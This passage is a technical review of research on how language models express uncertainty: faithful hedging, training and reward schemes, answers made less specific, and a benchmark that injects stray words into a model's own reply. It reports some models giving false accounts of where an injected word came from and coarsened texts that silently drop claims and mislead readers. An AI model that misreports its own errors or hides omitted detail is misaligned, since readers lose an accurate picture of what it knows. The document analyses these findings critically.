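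In 2024, words such as "probably" mostly did not match models' confidence. Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all since replaced by newer models, on two sets of factual questions. They scored how well the decisiveness of each model's answers matched its confidence. When asked plainly, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When instructed to hedge if uncertain, the best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets. The link between decisiveness and confidence remained weak because the models hedged some answers they had high confidence in and stated doubtful ones without hedging.

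The decisiveness ratings are also rough because another language model supplies them. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared the 2024 rating method with human judgments of the same hedges and found a correlation of only 0.21. Their own version of the method reached 0.67. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) ran the 2024 method with GPT-5 as the rater. The mean squared error implies that GPT-5's ratings typically differed from the human ratings by about 17 points out of 100. Differences of a few hundredths between faithfulness scores therefore mean little.

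### Asking for better hedges

The easiest remedy is to change the model's instructions. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets ranging from trivia to mathematics. The models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 without any instruction about uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions for each dataset. The exact wording of the instruction made little difference.

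The MetaFaith method uses one language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write system instructions for another. A master prompt tells the first model to base these instructions on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The most successful instructions described the second model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. The second model needs no further training, so the method also works on commercial models whose inner workings are not public.

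On the PopQA trivia questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request to hedge and 0.75 with these instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.60 to about 0.73. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons.

Liu and colleagues tested four models with only the examples of hedges, without the metacognitive part. The examples alone produced between about half and three-quarters of the improvement, and GPT-4o mini still reached 0.68 to 0.69. The metacognitive part therefore played a smaller role than they imply by calling it crucial. Much of the benefit may come from giving the model a wider choice of phrases. And since a model could score 0.75 with one lukewarm hedge, these scores leave some doubt about how closely the new hedges matched the model's confidence in each answer.

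### Training on answers with matching hedges

Instructions have to accompany every request, and a model may follow them badly. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, instead train the model to hedge without being told. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, prepares the training examples in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
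2. Divide it into assertions.
3. Estimate the confidence of each assertion by checking it against the model's other answers to the same question.
4. Choose a hedge from a fixed table. For example, "certain" stands for confidence above 0.9, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, "unlikely" for 0.2 to 0.3, and "impossible" for 0.1 or less.
5. Join the hedged assertions into a new answer.

The model then trains on its own answers with the hedges added. If it named the wrong date in six samples out of ten, it would learn to write "It is likely that Einstein was born on 10 March 1879." The method needs no answer key because it only matches the wording to how often the model gives an answer.

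Eikema and colleagues applied it to three small open models, using ten samples for each of 5,654 PopQA questions. OLMo2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 when the hedge was part of the sentence, and to 0.73 when a separate phrase such as "It is likely" followed the answer. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions. The share of PopQA answers containing the right name fell from 23.6% to 21.9%.

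Some of the trained model's answers are strange, though. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The hedge matches the model's low confidence, but the reply doesn't answer the question. A person this unsure would say "I don't know" or present the name as a guess. Such answers were common, and OLMo2 13B described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of cases.

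"Impossible" is also a poor word for low confidence. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over twenty directors, one of whom is correct, it will call each of them impossible, including the correct one. The accuracy figures don't reflect this problem because the researchers checked only whether the right name appeared somewhere in the answer. "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*" would count as correct, since he did direct it.

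### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) separates the estimate of confidence from the choice of words. In the first stage, the model learns to attach a numerical confidence score to every sentence. In the second, another model turns the scores into hedges and rewrites the answer to read naturally. Developers can adapt the second stage to different readers without repeating the compute-intensive training.

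The first stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each training question, and the researchers compare its confidence scores with estimates from repeated samples. Let F be the share of sentences whose scores come close enough to those estimates. The model must also predict F, and the accuracy of its prediction, P, gives

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

When an answer is more faithful than the average for that question, the training multiplies the faithfulness part of the reward signal by 1 + Z, where Z is higher the more accurately the model predicts what share of the answer's scores are close enough. If that share is 80% and the model predicts 80%, Z is 1 and the signal doubles. If the model predicts 30%, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so a model can't get one by correctly predicting that it did badly. Separate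 rewards for correct answers and for calibration discourage the model from sacrificing either.

The training used 2,000 PopQA questions, and the tests covered ten datasets. The table gives average faithfulness for two of the models:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith instructions | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
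| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with the multiplier | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, with scores rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 0.17 of the 0.24 improvement. For Qwen, it made the result slightly worse, and the whole gain depended on the multiplier. Two models are too few to show which pattern is typical.

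These scores come from a revised version of the 2024 measure, so they are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Llama's starting score of 0.60 may not be on the same scale as the rest of the column, because its starting scores on all ten datasets match, to two decimal places, those in *MetaFaith*, which used the older measure. The comparison between the two kinds of reinforcement learning does not depend on that figure.

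Both small models scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61), even though the larger models had MetaFaith instructions. But Gemini answered 78% of the questions correctly and the trained Llama model only 41%, so most users would still be better off with Gemini. The multiplier raised Llama's faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84 but worsened its calibration, increasing its Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and correctness) from 0.20 to 0.26. Liu and colleagues leave developers to decide whether faithfulness or calibration matters more for a given use.

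### The same hedge for different levels of confidence

All these scores are based on what people ordinarily take a hedge to mean. A model could consistently use hedges to mean something else. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, it would mislead a new reader, but someone who knew the habit could correct for it.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models used each hedge at a consistent level of confidence across 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. A reader who had learned how much confidence "likely"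 indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject would therefore need to relearn it for another.

The models seemed to rank their hedges fairly consistently, but for most of them this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a separate category. Excluding unhedged sentences lowered the correlation between rankings from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. Whether a model hedges is therefore a more reliable sign of its confidence than whether it chooses "probably" or "possibly".

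*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) suggests something similar about an older model, GPT-4o. On a set of science questions, the average probability that went with "I think" was 0.71, compared with 0.68 for "almost certain" and 0.65 for "I'm confident", although most people would take "I think" to express the least confidence of the three.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which covers seven models, reports that distillation, or training one model on another's output, changes a model's confidence but not necessarily its decisiveness. A distilled model could therefore become more or less sure of its answers and still sound as certain as before.

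Part of the difficulty is putting a known number into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this step alone by giving nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods and cancer. Each forecast consisted of 100 probability estimates. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was.

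Most models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but stronger phrases often did not go with higher numbers. The researchers call this miscalibration, though they are not measuring whether the forecasts come true. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, and no model exceeded 0.40 on uncertainty. Giving the models the summary statistics instead of leaving them to work these out did not help, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing the words.

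The uncertainty scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Even the widest forecasts had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so the phrase "completely uncertain" fit none of them, but the scoring penalised models for leaving any of the seven phrases unused. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

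### When the model is consistently wrong

Wording that matches a model's confidence can still mislead readers if the model is wrong. Suppose all ten samples wrongly gave Einstein's birthday as 10 March. The model's confidence would be 1.0, so stating that date without a hedge would get a perfect score. Adding "probably" would lower the score to 0.7, although it would serve the reader better.

Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent confident mistakes. They argue that earlier training or a search tool should make the model's answers accurate, while the hedges should show how consistently the model gives them. This is a fair defence, because it helps readers to know which answers are guesses. But readers will take "It is certain that Einstein was born on 10 March" as a claim about Einstein, not as a description of how often the model gives that answer.

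The alternative is to train confidence against the truth. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, have the model state a probability p that its answer is right. It earns 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the real chance of being right is q, the average reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p = q. The model therefore does best by stating its real chance of being right, and gains nothing on average by exaggerating. Before this training, the model stated a confidence above 70% on 88.6% of its wrong answers. Afterwards it did so on 3.9%. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%.

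This addresses the objection more directly than a faithful hedge does, but it requires questions with known answers, which Faithful Uncertainty Tuning does not. The model must also have some internal signal that distinguishes its mistakes from its knowledge. If that signal is the same for a misconception as for a fact, the model can at most learn to be less confident about questions of that kind.

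Instructions can also improve calibration. Tao and colleagues converted hedges into numbers and compared them with accuracy. On the SimpleQA test, telling GPT-5 mini to hedge when unsure reduced the average gap between the two from 0.48 to 0.34, which is still large.

Training a model for calibration can conflict with making its hedges faithful. In *MetaFaith*, two of three established calibration methods sharply lowered faithfulness. One, which has the model set out facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence, lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. The third method, which rescales the model's probabilities, raised faithfulness in half of the 16 tests. A developer who wants both calibration and faithfulness probably has to reward both, as the metacognitive training does.

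The faithfulness measure doesn't test the exact wording of quotations, because the confidence estimates it relies on don't. Ten different paraphrases of Grice's rule about evidence may not contradict one another, so an unhedged "Grice wrote" in front of any of them would score as faithful. To detect doubt about the wording, the comparison would have to treat any difference between two quotations as a disagreement.

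### Which part of the answer is in doubt

"Probably 10 March 1879" doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain. Suppose again that six of ten samples give that date. The other four could differ from it in several ways:

| The other four samples | Part in doubt |
|---|---|
| 11, 12, 14 and 14 March 1879 | Day |
| 10 April, 10 May, 10 May and 10 June 1879 | Month |
| 10 March in 1877, 1878, 1880 and 1880 | Year |

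The confidence is 0.6 in every row, so the hedge is the same. Someone who needs only the year could rely on the answer in the first two cases and should check it in the third, but she can't tell from the wording which case she is in.

The natural reply is to hedge each part separately. In the first case, the model could write, "Einstein was born in March 1879, probably on the 10th." The measure can score this because it averages over assertions. The month and year have a gap of 0 and the day a gap of 0.1, so the answer scores 0.95, compared with 0.90 for hedging the whole date. That difference is small compared with the difference in usefulness, so training on this score alone would only weakly favor hedging just the uncertain part.

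The existing methods also don't teach a model to hedge only the uncertain part of an answer. Eikema and colleagues skipped dividing answers into assertions during training, because at least 98% of the short answers contained only one. The metacognitive training attaches one confidence score to each sentence. Liu and Cohan told their models to use at most one hedge per sentence and discarded sentences with more. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can hedge the day in a date while stating the month and year firmly.

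The closest work is again by Guo and colleagues, who point out that a single score for a whole answer can't identify the step that caused the risk. In a second experiment, they trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning wherever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. If the chance of being right is q, using the marker gives a higher expected score when 3.5q exceeds 5q − 2(1 − q), or when q is below about 57%.

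After training on this scheme, the model included a marker with 59% of its wrong answers across six datasets, up from 38%, and its accuracy rose from 18% to 29%. The marker can trigger a search before the model settles on an answer. But it flags a whole step of reasoning, and recalling a date may take only one step, so the marker might not show whether the day or the year is uncertain. Many products also hide the reasoning, so their users would never see the marker.

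Hedging each part of an answer separately doesn't always work either. Suppose a model answers "10 March 1879" in six samples and "4 May 1881" in four. "Probably March, and probably 1879" would suggest that May 1879 was possible, although no sample gave it. "10 March 1879 or, less likely, 4 May 1881" would be clearer. Yona and colleagues mention such lists of alternatives as another way to express uncertainty but leave them out of their measure. When only the day is in doubt, the model could also answer just "March 1879".

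A hedge on a quotation is hard to interpret. "Grice probably wrote" could mean that the model is unsure of the author, the wording, or both. Someone who wants to print the sentence needs to know which, because they would have to look for the source if the author is in doubt, but might only need to remove the quotation marks if the wording is.

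## Giving a less specific answer instead of a guess

If a model's answers about Einstein's birthday agree on the year but not on the day and month, the model can answer just "1879". Unlike "probably 10 March 1879", this gives only the reliable part of the date, so it contains no false day for someone to copy. Researchers have developed methods that produce such coarser answers automatically, but they designed these methods to reduce errors, and a correct answer doesn't necessarily tell the reader that some detail is missing.

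### Finding what the answers have in common

Suppose a model answers "When was Einstein born?" 20 times. It gives 14 March 1879 seven times, 4 November 1879 six times, 10 March 1879 five times and 14 March 1880 twice.

| Level | Most common value | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 14 March 1879 | 7 |
| Month | March 1879 | 12 |
| Year | 1879 | 18 |
| Decade | 1870s | 18 |
| Century | 19th century | 20 |

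The most common day happens to be right, but 13 of the 20 answers contradict it. Only two contradict the year.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced the approach of giving a less specific answer instead of a guess in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024). They built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of factual questions that each have several correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For "Who is the author of *The Golden Gate*?", the accepted answers are "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist". According to *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 study found that models' usual answers were too specific and often wrong.

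The same study proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), which samples several answers, then prompts the model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "IDK" if they have nothing meaningful in common. An example in the prompt combines the birthplaces Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin into "Germany".

DRAG needs several samples for every question, which makes it slow and expensive. If the model follows the instruction literally, a single stray answer can also make the final answer much less specific. If 19 answers were Hamburg and one was Vienna, the most specific answer that fits them all would be "Europe". In the Einstein example, the two answers with 1880 would rule out 1879.

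### Training a model to stop at the year

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, train the model to give the coarser answer directly, so that it needs only one attempt per question afterwards. They took 1,640 people from a Wikipedia list of important biographies and asked four open models when and where each person was born and died. For each question in the training set, they followed these steps:

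1. Sample 20 answers from the model.
2. Work out the coarser values that each answer implies. "14 March 1879" implies March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century, and a city implies a region, a country and a continent.
3. Choose the finest value that at least 16 of the 20 answers share.
4. Rewrite suitable sampled answers so that they give this value, keeping their wording where possible. If no value reaches 16, use "I don't know" instead. If fewer than 16 answers contain a usable value, discard the question.
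5. Fine-tune the model (train it further) on the resulting answers.

In the Einstein example, the model would learn to write "Einstein was born in 1879."

The right level depends on the model. The smallest of the four, LFM2.5-1.2B, rarely gave the same day 16 times, while the largest, Gemma 4 31B, often did:

| Training answer | LFM2.5-1.2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 89 | 1,318 |
| Month | 91 | 268 |
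| Year | 626 | 561 |
| Decade or century | 1,020 | 91 |
| "I don't know" (dates and places) | 748 | 105 |

Five percent of the training, by weight, used GRANOLA-EQ questions on other subjects, such as who founded a company. For these, Ellinger and Groh tested whether the model could recognise the correct answer at each level of detail by checking whether it gave that answer a higher probability than each of 20 wrong ones. They then trained it on the most specific answer that passed, provided that all the less specific ones passed too.

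After training, Gemma sensibly gave less specific answers to some questions. Before training, it said the film director David Lean died on 20 April 1991, when the correct date was 16 April. Afterwards, it answered "April 1991".

The method for dates and places relies only on agreement between samples, so it keeps any error that the model repeats in every sample. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's sampled answers gave 1898, and so did the trained model.

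### Scoring a correct but coarse answer

Ellinger and Groh needed a score that rewards detail without rewarding guesses. They assume that, before any answer, the date could fall anywhere in a span of 1,000 years. An answer narrows that span to a width w, measured in years, and if it is correct it earns

G = log(1,000 ÷ w) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ (1/365))

A correct exact day, which has a width of 1/365 of a year, scores 1. A correct year scores log(1,000) ÷ log(365,000), or about 0.54. A wrong answer at any level of specificity scores −1, and "I don't know" scores 0.

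Suppose a model would get Einstein's exact birthday right 40% of the time and the year right 95% of the time. Its average scores would be

- exact day: 0.40 × 1 − 0.60 × 1 = −0.20
- year: 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.46

The model should therefore give the year. Abstaining would score 0, which is better than guessing the day, but it would leave out a year that is almost certainly right.

Under the same formula, an answer with probability p of being right has an average score of pG − (1 − p). This is positive, and so better than abstaining, when p exceeds 1/(1 + G).

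| Level | Score if correct | Beats "I don't know" above |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

A less specific answer earns fewer points when it is right, so it has to be right more often to score better than abstaining. The training, however, requires the same 80% agreement at every level of specificity. If agreement matched accuracy, a century supported by exactly 16 of 20 answers would average about −0.06 points, slightly worse than abstaining. A day supported by 15 answers would average 0.50 but fall below the threshold. When Ellinger and Groh compared thresholds of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, 80% gave the best average, although individual models did better with others.

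The scale is somewhat arbitrary. Writing 10 March instead of 14 March loses as many points as naming the wrong century. A correct year earns more than half the points even when the reader needs the day and month, for example to send a birthday card. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their score doesn't account for what the reader needs the answer for.

### Gains for three models and a mixed result for the fourth

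The score for places is similar and depends on how many cities an answer leaves possible. The table shows average scores on people left out of the training. "Fixed level" means shortening any of the untrained model's answers that are more specific than a chosen level, such as the year or the country.

| Model | Dates: before | Dates: trained | Dates: fixed level | Places: before | Places: trained | Places: fixed level |
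|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Training improved the three smaller models on both kinds of question. The fixed level is a demanding comparison because the researchers chose whichever level scored best on the test itself. The trained models matched or beat it in all six comparisons, but the advantage was statistically clear in only three: dates for Ministral, and places for LFM and Qwen.

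Always answering at a fixed level of detail can work well because many wrong dates contain the right year. Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. For Gemma, the same rule scored 0.30 on dates, nearly twice the score from training. On places, training made no clear difference to Gemma, but instructing it to give a broader answer when unsure raised its score to 0.33. DRAG also beat the trained versions of Ministral and Qwen on places, but it needs 20 samples per question.

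The gains depend heavily on the penalty for errors. If a wrong answer scored 0 instead of −1, training would have lowered all four models' scores on places and Qwen's score on dates. Someone who can easily check an answer might therefore prefer the original model's more specific guesses.

Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on kinds of questions that the training had not covered, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. Accuracy rose by 11 to 33 percentage points, but some correct answers were too vague to be much use. For example, the *Henriade* is by Voltaire. When asked who wrote it, LFM named Jean Racine before the training and answered "a French author" afterwards.

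Gemma's accuracy also rose on these questions, but at a high price:

| Gemma's answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 36% |
| Wrong | 24% | 61% |
| Abstained | 51% | 3% |

The training almost eliminated the model's admissions of ignorance, and most of the new answers were wrong. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the 80% threshold may encourage answering despite disagreement, but they did not test this by retraining at another threshold. The mix of examples may also have contributed, since only 105 of Gemma's 4,414 training answers were "I don't know". This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants models to disclose gaps in their knowledge.

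Coarseness is harder to measure for questions like these, which have no fixed scale like days, months and years. Ellinger and colleagues developed Granuscore, which rates any text from 0 to 100, with higher scores for coarser wording. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, the same sentence with "the United States" scores 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. The software places each phrase on a learned map of concepts, where general terms lie near the centre and specific ones towards the edge.

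Granuscore correctly identified the coarser answer in 89% of pairs answering the same GRANOLA-EQ question. On the models' full answers, it agreed with human judgments on 58% of pairs, compared with 64% for counting words and 70% for the two methods combined. Granuscore can therefore help compare how coarse two answers are, but it doesn't detect whether the coarser one comes with a notice.

### Coarsening one claim at a time

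A biography may contain 50 claims, some well supported and others guesses. Abstaining from the whole text because of a few doubtful claims would waste the rest. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose Selective Abstraction, which coarsens each claim separately:

1. The model writes the text.
2. It splits the text into claims, each giving one fact about one person or thing.
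3. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, each of which follows from the one before, and rates those as well.
5. The software selects the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies.
6. The model turns the selected claims into a new text.

For example, a model might rate "born on 10 March 1879" at 55, "born in March 1879" at 70 and "born in 1879" at 92. With a threshold of 85, the new text would include only the year.

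Goren and colleagues judge the result by two quantities:

- risk = 1 − (claims that evidence supports ÷ all claims in the text)
- coverage = information in the new text ÷ information in the original

To measure the information in a claim, they count how many things of the same kind it could describe:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. By these counts, "born in London" contains 0.39 units of information and "born in England" contains 0.28. Replacing London with England therefore keeps about 70% of the information that deleting the claim would lose.

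Raising the threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage. Goren and colleagues plot risk against coverage and compare the areas under the curves, where a smaller area means less risk for the same amount of information. They tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 broader questions. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, Selective Abstraction reduced the area by an average of 21% on the biographies and 13% on the other questions. The largest of the ten reductions was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. These percentages describe the area under the curve, not the share of errors removed.

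The series of vaguer versions seems to account for only part of the benefit. When the researchers let the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely instead, Selective Abstraction reduced the area by a further 7–8% on average. On a small sample, Selective Abstraction also increased one model's time per biography from 8.5 seconds to about 80.

The method relies on the model's own confidence ratings, so it leaves false claims unchanged when the model rates them highly. One model's biography of the film director George Cukor gave an exact but false birth date and listed his death as 11 August 1993, though he died in January 1983. With a threshold of 75, the revised text correctly placed his birth in the 1890s but kept the false date of death.

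### Whether a reader can tell

The final rewriting step hides most signs that claims have been made less specific. The instructions call for fluent, well-structured text but don't require the model to mark those claims. They also require it to leave out vague or uninformative statements, which are the most likely to make a reader suspicious.

A few get through anyway. With a threshold of 98, the Cukor biography ends, "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." Most readers would notice the oddity. "Born in the 1890s" is less conspicuous, and "born in 1899" would look normal. The biography with the lower threshold may even mislead readers who notice the vague birth date, because they may take it as a sign of doubt and conclude that the exact date of death is reliable.

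Dropping one claim can also change what a reader infers from another. A model's account of the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, said that it raised $115 million in eight weeks and another $2.8 million during the 2010s. With a threshold of 90, the new version mentions only the $2.8 million. Even if that figure is accurate, a reader would naturally take it as the total and think the campaign raised about one-fortieth of what the original account reported. Nothing in the text indicates that a larger sum was left out.

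Goren and colleagues recommend "transparency about when abstraction has been applied" in high-stakes uses, but their system doesn't provide it, and they didn't test whether readers notice the coarsening. They had a language model judge which text was more useful in 100 pairs of original and coarsened texts. It chose the coarsened text 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. Among GPT-5.2's texts, it chose the original 12 times and the coarsened text 3 times, perhaps because GPT-5.2 made fewer errors for coarsening to remove. A human judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the model on 25. Both judges saw both versions, but an ordinary reader sees only one and may not suspect that a more detailed version existed.

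Ellinger and Groh's training answers also give the coarser value without marking the change. When they rewrite a dated answer, they discard everything after the sentence with the date, so a caveat in the next sentence would be lost. Their two human judges compared how detailed the answers were, and one also checked correctness, but neither assessed whether detail seemed to be missing. Under the scoring instructions, "The exact day is unknown, but she died in 1900" counts as an ordinary answer, so a model would earn the same score with or without saying that the exact day is unknown.

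### Whether vagueness counts as disclosure

The argument that a less specific answer is enough draws on ordinary conversation. In Grice's example, the reply "Somewhere in the South of France" lets the listener infer that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, someone who asks a model for a day and gets a year can see that the day is missing. If the model could only have guessed the day, the reader loses little by not seeing the guess.

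Goren and colleagues give a supporting example from 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard falsely claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true. There seems to be little reason to tell a reader of that sentence that the model had considered calling the pictures the first.

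Readers can infer from a less specific answer that the model lacks the exact one only if they know how much detail to expect. "1879" is plainly incomplete as an answer to "On what day was Einstein born?" but complete as an answer to "When was Einstein born?" Ellinger and Groh worded their questions the second way. A request for a biography doesn't specify how detailed any particular fact should be.

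Vagueness must also be a reliable sign of doubt. Ellinger and Groh measured how much more often their trained models gave coarser answers to questions on which the original model had low confidence. They express this as an odds ratio, where 1 would mean no connection. By one measure, it ranged from 1.31 for LFM on one set of questions to 11.26 for Qwen on another. Suppose a model coarsens half of its low-confidence answers, and there are as many high-confidence answers as low-confidence ones:

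| Odds ratio | High-confidence answers coarsened | Coarsened answers that had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | 43% | 54% |
| 11.26 | 8% | 86% |

In the first case, the reader would learn almost nothing from the vagueness. In the second, she could reasonably treat it as a sign of doubt, if she could recognise it. The researchers identified the less specific answers by comparing them with the original model's answers, which the reader can't see.

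When a chatbot gives a year without the day, the answer can be called an unmarked coarsening because it doesn't show why the day is missing. The model may lack the day, it may be keeping its answer short, or historians may not know the day either. Wikidata, for example, gives only a year or a century for some ancient people. A reader could look elsewhere in the first case, ask again in the second, and stop looking in the third.

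Whether a less specific answer signals uncertainty depends on the question. If the user specified the level of detail, a less specific answer openly falls short, and she knows at least that something is missing. Otherwise, nothing shows her that detail was left out, although this usually does less harm than a false date. Long texts are the main exception, because the missing detail can change the meaning of what remains, as it did with the charity's $2.8 million. Anthropic's guidance for Claude would require more than a vague answer in such cases, since it says the model should make clear where its help falls short.

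### Adding "I know only the year"

A short sentence can settle most of this ambiguity. The table compares five answers from a model that is sure of the year but would guess 10 March, using Ellinger and Groh's scores:

| Answer | Score | What the reader learns about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Einstein was born on 10 March 1879." | −1 | Nothing |
| "Einstein was probably born on 10 March 1879." | −1 | Some part of the date is in doubt |
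| "Einstein was born in 1879." | 0.54 | The day and month are absent, for no stated reason |
| "Einstein was born in 1879. I know only the year." | 0.54 | The model lacks the day and month |
| "I don't know." | 0 | The model lacks the date, apparently including the year |

The fourth answer is the most useful of the five. It gives the correct year and shows that the full date is missing from the model's knowledge, so the reader can tell that another source may have it. The score does not count this notice of missing knowledge, so a developer who wanted such answers would have to reward it separately.

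Adding the notice to the training would be easy. When Ellinger and Groh's software replaces a date with a year, it has already found that the sampled answers disagree about the day, so it could add a sentence about that. "I'm not sure of the exact day" would be more accurate than "I know only the year", because the rule would reject a day even if 15 of 20 answers gave it, and the second wording would then understate what the model can recall.

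The notice also covers only the missing part. In the answer "Harold Urey was born in 1898. I know only the year", the year would be wrong, and admitting ignorance of the day might make readers more likely to believe it. Ellinger and Groh suggest giving a less specific answer and hedging what remains. That would help when the year is somewhat uncertain, but not here, because all 20 answers gave 1898.

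Selective Abstraction produces the original claim, the version it selected and the confidence in each, so an interface could underline the phrases that were made less specific and explain them on request. In a long text, this would be less tiresome than a notice after every such claim. A dropped claim leaves no phrase to underline, but the interface could add a note beside a related claim. In the charity campaign example, a note beside the $2.8 million could explain that the text leaves out another, less certain sum.

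## Training a model to report where it fell short

A model can report only the departures it detects. Ellinger and Groh could compare 20 sampled answers, but a model that writes one answer can use only the conversation and its own internal computation.

### A stray word in the model's own reply

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models detect an obvious fault in text they are still writing. Each model answered simple factual questions. Whenever it wrote "the", software replaced the word with an unrelated one, such as "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. The 101 replacements were 100 everyday objects and the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. Each of the 19 open models answered 100 questions with every replacement, for a total of 10,100 trials per model. Three of these models also labelled the replies, including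 their own, by majority vote. A reply could receive several labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of replies, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Remarked that a word was odd | 1–46% |
| Corrected | Still gave the right answer | 12–48% |
| Derailed | Became incoherent or fixated on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Switch aware | Stated that a word had been substituted | 0–1.3% |

When asked for the capital of Australia, one model wrote, "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." Another said that "Rowboat" in its answer about the days of the week was its own mistake, and apologised. A third called the odd word a typo in the user's question. So a model that flagged the odd word could still give a false account of where it came from.

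Fewer than one reply in a thousand was labeled as mentioning a substitution, and even that may be an overcount. One reply with that label says that "hammock should be replaced with Sunday", which proposes a correction but doesn't report that anyone had changed the text. The extra hint in "Mandela effect" raised flagging only from 16% to 22%, while derailment rose from 78% to 89%.

The test puts the models at a disadvantage because the software kept replacing words while a model tried to explain the problem, so words like "canoe" and "hammock" appeared in the explanation too. Such a reply will look incoherent to a judge, whatever the model would have written without the replacements. A model also has little evidence that someone is editing its output, so it is reasonable for it to attribute the odd words to its own error.

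Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. For all 19 models, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 higher in the eight tokens after each swap than in untouched answers. Cetoli concludes that every model registers the interference internally. A weaker conclusion seems safer, because text that follows a nonsense word is harder to predict no matter who put the word there. The size of the rise was also a poor guide to how often a model flagged its replies. The model with the largest rise flagged 13% of them, while the model that flagged most often (46%) had a rise of only 0.18.

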